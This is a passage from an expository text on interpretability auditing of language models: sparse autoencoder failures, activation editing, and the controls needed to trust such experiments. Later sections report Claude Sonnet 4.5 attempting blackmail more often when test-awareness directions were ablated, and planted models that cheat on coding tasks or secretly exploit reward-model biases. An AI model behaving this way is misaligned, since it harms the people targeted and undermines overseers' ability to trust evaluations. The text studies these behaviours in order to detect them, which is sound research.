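A concept that seems to have its own latent may be spread over several, which researchers call *feature splitting*. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. An auditor who removes the comma latent and sees no change might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use punctuation.

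Splitting tends to increase with dictionary size, and *Tree SAE* (2026) treats this as a defect. Splitting can also be useful when it separates the meanings of a polysemantic feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how a latent for both senses of "bank" might split into one for investment banks and one for river banks.

*Feature absorption* is worse for an audit because it leaves gaps that are hard to notice. A latent for words that start with S may be inactive on the word "short" because a separate latent for "short" also encodes its first letter. *Tree SAE* gives an example closer to auditing, in which a latent for female names becomes one for female names except Lily.

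The training objective favors latents that combine meanings. Suppose the direction for "female name" is (1, 0) and the direction for "Lily" is (0, 1), so that the name Lily produces the activation (1, 1). Two separate latents would each need an amount of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the same activation with an amount of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty is therefore lower when the "Lily" latent also represents "female name" and the general latent stays inactive.

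If an auditor removed the general latent from a hiring model, the edit would erase gender information for applicants called Mary but not for those called Lily, so it would understate how much the model uses gender. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes detecting absorption by comparing the latent with a probe trained on female names. If the probe gives Lily a high score while the latent stays at zero, and some other active latent has a direction close to the probe's, absorption is the likely cause. A proposed remedy, *C²R* (2026), adds a training penalty for spreading one concept over several latents.

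A latent can stay inactive when its concept is present, even if its direction is nearly right. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal (2026) with 22 features whose directions an autoencoder had recovered with a cosine above 0.9. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the matching latents never became active when their feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a degraded one. Removing an inactive latent changes nothing, even if the model uses the concept.

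The most serious doubts concern whether autoencoders find a model's concepts in the first place. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts in real text are, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. Yet three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all of these were the most common ones. An unreported concept may well be rare in the text on which researchers train an autoencoder, so this is a bad sign for auditing. (When all directions were equally common, one kind recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none.)

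Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose encoder or directions stayed at or near their random starting values. They used real activations, for which the true directions are unknown. The partly random versions did about as well on standard tests. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoders, on how well a description predicts when a latent is active, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the model. So a latent may not be one of the model's own concepts even if it has a convincing label and editing it changes the output.

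Trained directions may still be better than random ones. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which still allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a concept at right angles to the start, and every version also trained its remaining parts. Shi and colleagues cite another test, on how a language model identifies the person a sentence refers to, in which an autoencoder with random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. They also cite studies in which simple probes and average differences beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts and steering. For a concept that an auditor can already name, an average difference over well-matched examples seems the better starting point, and latents are more useful for suggesting what else the difference contains.

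### When there is no race direction to remove

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the choice of sense matters more than the overlap of directions. They asked Llama 3 models to pair "black" and "white" with other words, such as "revolver" and "wallet", and compared base models, trained only to predict text, with *aligned* versions, trained further to behave acceptably.

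When asked directly, the aligned 70-billion-parameter model agreed with stereotyped statements linking "black" to negative things 8% of the time, compared with 50% for the base model. In the pairing task, however, the aligned model matched "black" with the negative, guilty or weapon-related word in 91.4% of cases and the base model in 64.1%, where random pairing would give 50%. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the aligned model's figure fell to 38.5%.

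To find out which sense the models represented, Sun and colleagues turned to the 8-billion-parameter versions. They took the activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing prompts and inserted them into a question that asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. Their score is the rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race":

| Source of the activations | Aligned model | Base model |
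|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", no context | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| The same words, described as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names that suggest race | −0.345 | −0.038 |

The aligned model represented the ambiguous words almost exactly as it represented colours. It could still represent race, as the result for names shows.

Suppose an auditor computes a race direction as Karvonen and Marks did and projects it out while the model does the pairing task. The activation at the word "black" may have almost no component along that direction, so the output would stay the same and the auditor might conclude that the model isn't racially biased. Removing race could even make the bias worse. Sun and colleagues recorded the activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and used them to replace the activations for those words in the pairing prompts. The share of stereotyped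 pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, with the largest effect in early layers. They suggest that representing race activates the safeguards a model learned in training, which otherwise stay off.

These results could also be explained without race. The model may take "black" as a colour and pair it with guilt and weapons because English associates dark colours with them. Telling the model explicitly that the words were colours left the figure at 93.6%. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, which is a reasonable standard for harm to readers. But in an audit of what the model uses, finding no race along the direction could be the correct result. The injection experiment can't fully separate the two explanations because it replaced the whole activation, not just a race component. Inserting activations from a phrase about colour would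 show how much of the fall comes from the replacement itself.

Luo and colleagues argue that a large dictionary helps with ambiguous words. For the phrase "killing time", they expect sparse coding to select "spend" and "time" over "kill", whose direction mixes harmful and harmless uses. This is plausible when the context makes the sense clear. The context in the pairing task does not, so the decomposition would presumably return "colour", and the auditor would still have the same question about the output.

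### The angle between task and shortcut

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes using overlap as a warning sign. At each layer, he trains one linear probe for the task and another for a suspected shortcut, and takes the cosine between their weight vectors, ignoring the sign:

CDRE = |w_task · w_shortcut| / (‖w_task‖ ‖w_shortcut‖)

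CDRE stands for Correlation-Dependent Representational Entanglement. The idea is that a model can represent a shortcut without harm as long as the shortcut's direction is not close to the task's direction.

Singh trained two models with about a billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data with planted or natural shortcuts. In one dataset of film reviews, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive and negative reviews began with different speaker labels. The third task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the shortcut was the number of words they shared. The table gives results for Llama when the shortcut matched the label in 99% of the training data. The gap is accuracy on test data with the shortcut minus accuracy on test data without it. The last column gives the gap after training with a penalty on the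 overlap.

| Shortcut | CDRE | Gap | Gap with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 0.28 | 30.2 points | 20.3 points |
| Speaker label | 0.007 | 14.0 points | 14.2 points |
| Shared words | not given | 15.0 points | 4.8 points |

Singh treats the speaker label as a control in which the shortcut is easy to decode but does little harm. That description fits Gemma in some runs, but Llama's gap of 14 points is almost as large as the one for shared words, and in a separate set of runs it was 30 points, twice as large. The cosine was still close to zero. In plots of Llama's training, CDRE also covers nearly the same range for both shortcuts, roughly 0.1 to 0.15, so it doesn't separate them well.

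The gains from the penalty need replication too. Accuracy without the shortcut rose by exactly 10.0 points in all four cases where the penalty helped, which would be a surprising coincidence on 2,000 test examples. The plots of repeated runs are labeled "illustrative".

A small cosine between a shortcut direction and a task probe doesn't rule out the shortcut, because a classifier can give weight to two perpendicular directions. In the bird classifier with score = s + 3m, the shape and signature directions are perpendicular, yet the signature counts for three times as much as the shape. To find out whether a classifier uses a shortcut, a researcher could compare the shortcut direction with the classifier's output weights instead of the probe, or edit the shortcut and measure how the score changes.

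The cosine is more useful for estimating how much an edit to one concept will also affect another. If later layers read the task along the probe's direction, projecting out a shortcut direction that has a cosine of 0.28 with it lowers that readout by about 8%, while a cosine of 0.6 lowers it by 36%. An auditor can calculate this for age and credit history before making any edit, but only if they have already thought to check credit history.

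## Checking that the effect comes from the concept

Suppose an auditor removes an age direction from a lending model. Approvals for applicants over sixty rise by 10 percentage points, and age never appears in the model's reasoning. The model may be using age without reporting it, but several other things could have caused the rise. The auditor can exclude many of them by repeating the experiment and changing one thing each time.

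### Random directions of the same size

Any large enough disturbance may flip a borderline decision. Editing along random directions shows how much change to expect from disturbance alone.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) compared concept directions with random noise in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They added a concept direction, such as the one for "love", to the middle layers while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation. Then they stopped steering, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, and measured the probability of "yes". Concept directions raised that probability by 21.1 percentage points on average. Gaussian noise with the same norm at each layer raised it by 0.24 points, so general disturbance can't explain most of the effect.

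There was one exception among the 16 prompts in this control. It asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient and included a poetic text about attention. Here noise raised "yes" by 10.9 points and concept directions by 45.1, so disturbance might account for about a quarter of the effect. The exception also shows that the small average hides some cancellation. For 16 prompts to average +0.24 with one at +10.9, the other 15 must average about −0.5. It is therefore better to report the control for each prompt. (The full study used 24 prompts, so eight have no noise control.)

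For a projection edit, the experimenter has to make sure that removing the concept component and removing a random component change the activation by the same amount. Matching the lengths of the two directions isn't enough, since both are always one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the component along a random direction is typically 1/64 of the activation's length, or 1.6%. If the age component is 10% of that length, removing it moves the activation about six times as far as removing a random component, which makes the control too easy to pass.

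Even a matched random direction is a lenient control, because later layers respond more to some directions than to others. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how much a small step along a direction changes next-token scores. The change was 90.4% larger for average-difference directions than for random directions of the same length. An average-difference direction could therefore have a larger effect than a random one because the model is more sensitive to it, regardless of what it represents.

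### Directions for other concepts

A stricter control uses directions for unrelated concepts, computed from the same kind of examples. If removing "plays tennis" raises approvals for older applicants as much as removing "over sixty" does, the effect isn't specific to age.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a control in its experiment on avoiding the name of an implied country. Inhibiting another concept from the same category by an equal amount had a slight effect, but a significantly smaller one than ablating the implied country itself.

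Pearson-Vogel and colleagues compared nine concepts with one another by asking the model which one they had injected. The table shows some results for one prompt, based on probabilities read at a late layer.

| Concept | Named when injected | Named on average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 8.1 |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 3.0 |
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 2.3 |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |
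| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 0.6 |

"Programming" has the highest hit rate, but partly because the model tends to name it whichever concept is injected. The evidence for "love" is more specific, although its hit rate is much lower. The model shows no sign of identifying "bread" or "death". A researcher who tested only "programming" would greatly overestimate how well the model identifies injected concepts.

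### A range of strengths

A result at a single strength may depend on an activation far outside the model's normal range. To test for this, the experimenter can move the component only a fraction t of the way to its target:

h′ = h − t(u·h − b)u

As t goes from 0 to 1, approvals should move in the predicted direction, possibly with a jump at the edge of an activation plateau. An effect that appears only when t is well above 1 is weaker evidence about how the model normally works. For example, J-lens swaps across 16 kinds of question produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. The extra 25 successes required inserting more of the new concept than there had been of the old one.

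Strong steering also damages the text. In Shafran and Geva's experiments, while the text stayed mostly fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in probability went to tokens already in the model's top 2.5%. In Llama and Mistral, other tokens gained substantial probability only as fluency broke down. If an edit produces an answer that was very unlikely before the edit, the experimenter should check whether the edited model still writes normally.

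Testing many strengths makes a false alarm more likely. With 14 strengths and a 5% false-alarm rate at each, the probability of at least one false alarm would be about 51% if the tests were independent. One solution is to choose the strength on some prompts and measure the effect on others, as Shafran and Geva did when they compared steering methods. Strengths for the random directions need to be chosen and tested in the same way.

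### General capability

An edit can close a gap between groups because the model can no longer read the applications and gives everyone the same answer. A general test such as MMLU would catch severe damage, but it is more relevant to ask about the applications themselves, such as what the applicant earns or how long they have held their job. If the model still answers these questions correctly after the edit, it is less likely that its decisions changed because it couldn't read the applications.

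### Inputs where the concept is absent

Removing age should have little effect on applicants who aren't old. Suppose the edit raises approvals from 40% to 50% for applicants over sixty, but also from 60% to 69% for those under forty. The gap between the groups has shrunk by only 1 point, and the other 9 points of the older group's increase come from a general push towards approval. This check would also expose the overlap error in the earlier example, where removing age changed the decision for a forty-year-old with a long credit history.

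Detection rates need the same comparison. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a document arguing that models can introspect, and the model then reported an injected thought 97% of the time when none had been injected.

Another version of this check applies the same edit but asks different questions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a direction that separates a model with broadly misaligned behaviour from the original. The injection raised "yes" by 2.0 points on the question about injected thoughts, but by 16.6 points on questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. They therefore don't interpret the result as the model detecting the injection.

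The control questions should have uncertain answers, because a probability near 0 or 100% hardly changes. Adding 1 to the log-odds of "yes" raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 0.1% to only 0.27%. In the main experiment, concept directions shifted obvious factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, which could still be consistent with a log-odds increase of 1. Questions that the model found confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points. With several prompts, these questions shifted more than the question about injected thoughts.

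### Edits that open an unused pathway

An edit can pass all these checks and still mislead if it affects the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023).

For example, let x be 1 for applicants over sixty and 0 for everyone else, let f be the strength of their finances, and suppose that

h = (x, 0, f)

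score = f + 2h₂

where h₂ is the second entry. No later layer reads the first entry, so age has no effect on the score. The second entry is always zero, although the score would respond if it weren't. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of component disconnected and the second kind dormant.

Now suppose that an auditor edits along u = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the two. Removing the component along u gives

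h′ = (x/2, −x/2, f)

and the score becomes f − x. An older applicant with f = 0.4 goes from 0.4 to −0.6, while younger applicants keep their scores. The auditor would conclude that the model had been favouring older applicants, when it wasn't using age at all.

We can expose the error by removing the disconnected part of the direction, which leaves (0, 1, 0). Editing along this remaining direction changes nothing because the second entry is already zero. Another warning sign is that the original edit sets the second entry to −0.5, a value it never has on real inputs.

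In this example, the average difference between older and younger applicants with similar finances is (1, 0, 0), so it avoids the problem. A dormant component doesn't vary with the concept, so an average difference contains little of it beyond sampling error. Methods that search for a direction by its effect on the output are more vulnerable. Makelov and colleagues found directions with this problem in GPT-2 using distributed alignment search, the method Nguyen and Tan used to find race subspaces.

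Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the examples in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is mainly about when to reject an account of a model's mechanism. An auditor can treat the warning signs as reasons to investigate further without settling that dispute.

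### When an edit has no effect

A null result can also be wrong. Suppose a model stores age in two components, both equal to 1, and a later layer uses whichever is larger. Setting only one of them to 0 doesn't change the value that layer uses, but setting both to 0 does. The experimenter can check for a remaining copy by training new probes on later activations after the edit. At least one probe should be non-linear, in case the remaining copy isn't linear. If any probe can still predict age, the null result isn't evidence that the model ignores it.

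Models can also compensate for an edit. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer, a later one often made up for part of the loss. Recovery can also happen in the text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes abandoned an off-topic answer and returned to the question while the steering was still active. A score based only on the finished reply would understate the edit's effect.

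Late layers may also hide an effect. In the *Latent Introspection* experiments, the difference between runs with and without an injection was largest around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then shrank sharply in the last two or three. With no background document, the injection raised the final probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Measuring at intermediate layers can reveal such effects, but an effect that never reaches the output isn't evidence that the model used the concept for its decision.

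### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The same direction can have a large effect on one input and none on another. Shafran and Geva write the effect of a small step along v as a product of three factors:

change in P ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

P is the total probability of the tokens of interest. J is the matrix of derivatives of the token scores with respect to the activation, so Jv lists the change in each score. The vector r has a 1 for each token of interest and a 0 for each other token. The standard deviation σ and the correlation are over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities.

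- **Capacity**, σ(Jv), is high when the step changes some scores much more than others.
- **Responsiveness**, σ(r), equals √(P(1 − P)). It is highest when P is 50% and close to zero when the answer is almost certain or almost impossible.
- **Alignment**, corr(r, Jv), is high when the scores that rise belong to the tokens of interest. It is negative when the step makes those tokens less likely.

For example, suppose a lending model gives "reject" a probability of 60%, "approve" 30% and "refer" 10%, and a step along v changes their scores by −1, +1 and 0 per unit. For "approve", capacity is 0.90, responsiveness is 0.46 and alignment is 0.95, which multiply to 0.39. A step of 0.1 therefore raises the probability of "approve" by about 3.9 percentage points.

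Shafran and Geva tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 50 concepts. The tokens of interest were words that express each concept. They compared inputs in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering towards a concept made its words less likely.

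The position of the edit matters for the same reason. In one example, the model was told that box A was blue and box B was green, then asked for the colour of box A. Steering towards "green" at the final token had over three times the capacity of steering at earlier tokens, but an alignment of only 0.14. Steering at the word "green" in the prompt had an alignment of 0.88, and its estimated effect on the answer was 3.2 times as large.

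An auditor would choose "approve" as the token to measure, rather than words about age. Borderline applications are the best ones to test, since the model may give a weak application such a low probability of approval that no reasonable edit changes the result. A null result on clear-cut cases is therefore weak evidence that age doesn't matter.

Shafran and Geva also trained probes restricted to high-capacity directions. Steering with these probes worked 17% to 118% better than with ordinary probes, depending on the model, but their median accuracy was lower (90.4% versus 93.8%). But in an audit, choosing directions partly for their effect on the output makes a false positive more likely, so the control's random directions should come from the same high-capacity subspace.

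### The statistics of 13 in 180

When Gurnee and colleagues ablated words related to being tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and in 0 of 180 without the ablation. The 95% Wilson intervals, which give a range for the true rate and work well with small counts, are 4.3% to 12.0% with the ablation and 0 to 2.1% without it. If the ablation made no difference, all 13 attempts would fall in the ablated runs by chance about once in 10,000 times.

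These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but they share six prompts, with 30 runs of each per condition. This hardly weakens the evidence that the ablation increased blackmail on these six prompts, because each prompt has its own comparison without the ablation. But it does limit what the result implies for other prompts. If two runs of the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of runs is

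n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is 180 and m is 30. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 would reduce 180 runs to the equivalent of about 46. The intervals would then widen to about 3% to 18% with the ablation and 0 to 8% without it.

The statistics also don't show whether the effect came from removing the suspicion of a test or from disturbing the model in general. That would take a control with random or unrelated directions, which Gurnee and colleagues don't report for this experiment. They did use one when they tested whether ablating the most active J-lens vectors made Claude describe experiences less often. There, they compared the result with equally large changes along other directions, including some from a sparse autoencoder. A similar control for the blackmail scenario would ablate the vectors for 28 unrelated words that are about as active as the test-related ones.

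Related evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder component whose J-lens readout included "fake" and "suspicious". With this component suppressed on the blackmail prompt, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50. This supports the link between such directions and written suspicion, but not the link between such directions and blackmail.

### Models with a planted concept

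Researchers can measure how often a method is wrong by testing it on models trained to have a hidden concept or goal, because they know what the method should find.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens on two such models. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and its misbehaviour had spread beyond coding. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, started its reply with "I", and looked for words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the ten highest-ranked words in the readout. These words appeared often in the cheating model's readout and almost never in a comparison model's.

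They were also common at an earlier stage of training, when the model had read synthetic documents about cheating but hadn't yet practised it. The readout may therefore partly reflect what the model had learned about cheating rather than an intention to cheat. Later safety training reduced the signal but didn't remove it.

The other model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this goal. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even for unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in the comparison model, or in the trained model when it was read with the logit lens.

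The comparison models matter as much as the planted ones because they show how often the method gives a false positive. But both tests only read the activations. The next step would be to edit them, for example by removing "reward" and "bias", and check whether the chocolate disappears from the recipes.

A benchmark without planted answers is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues also gave J-lens readouts to an automated auditor and scored the auditor on 18 claims about what a model was representing. The answers used for scoring came from an earlier study that used another interpretability tool, which translates activations into sentences. High scores therefore show that the two tools agree, but both could be wrong.

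### Whether asking or reading would have been enough

Internal methods are most useful when they find something that an auditor couldn't learn by questioning the model or reading its input. When Cywiński and colleagues tested models that hid a planted secret, writing the start of a model's reply worked better in most settings than reading its activations. An auditor should therefore try writing the start of the reply before concluding that only internal methods can find a concept.

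Testing several prompt wordings also matters, because a model that denies an influence under one prompt may well report it under another. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiments, detection accuracy for the same injections ranged from 50.1% (chance) to 84% under most prompts. The most accurate prompt combined a vague question with meaningless filler text.

Methods that translate activations into sentences need to be compared with a model that sees only the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests two such methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a second language model to answer questions about the activations from all tokens of a text. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into another prompt without further training. For comparison,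 the second model received the original text and no activations. The table gives average accuracy across six categories.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT did significantly better than using the text alone in a few categories, but neither method did better on average. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text gave an average accuracy of 0.64 for Llama, the same as LIT. The second model, called the verbalizer, could therefore succeed by recovering the input and using its own knowledge.

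In a further test, Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer and the tested model different knowledge, and the descriptions often reflected the verbalizer's knowledge instead of the tested model's. In a lending audit, a verbalizer might report concern about an applicant's age because the application includes a birth date and the verbalizer has learned that lenders sometimes discriminate. A text-only comparison would help catch this. Another test is to remove the age direction, leave the birth date in the text, and check whether the description changes.
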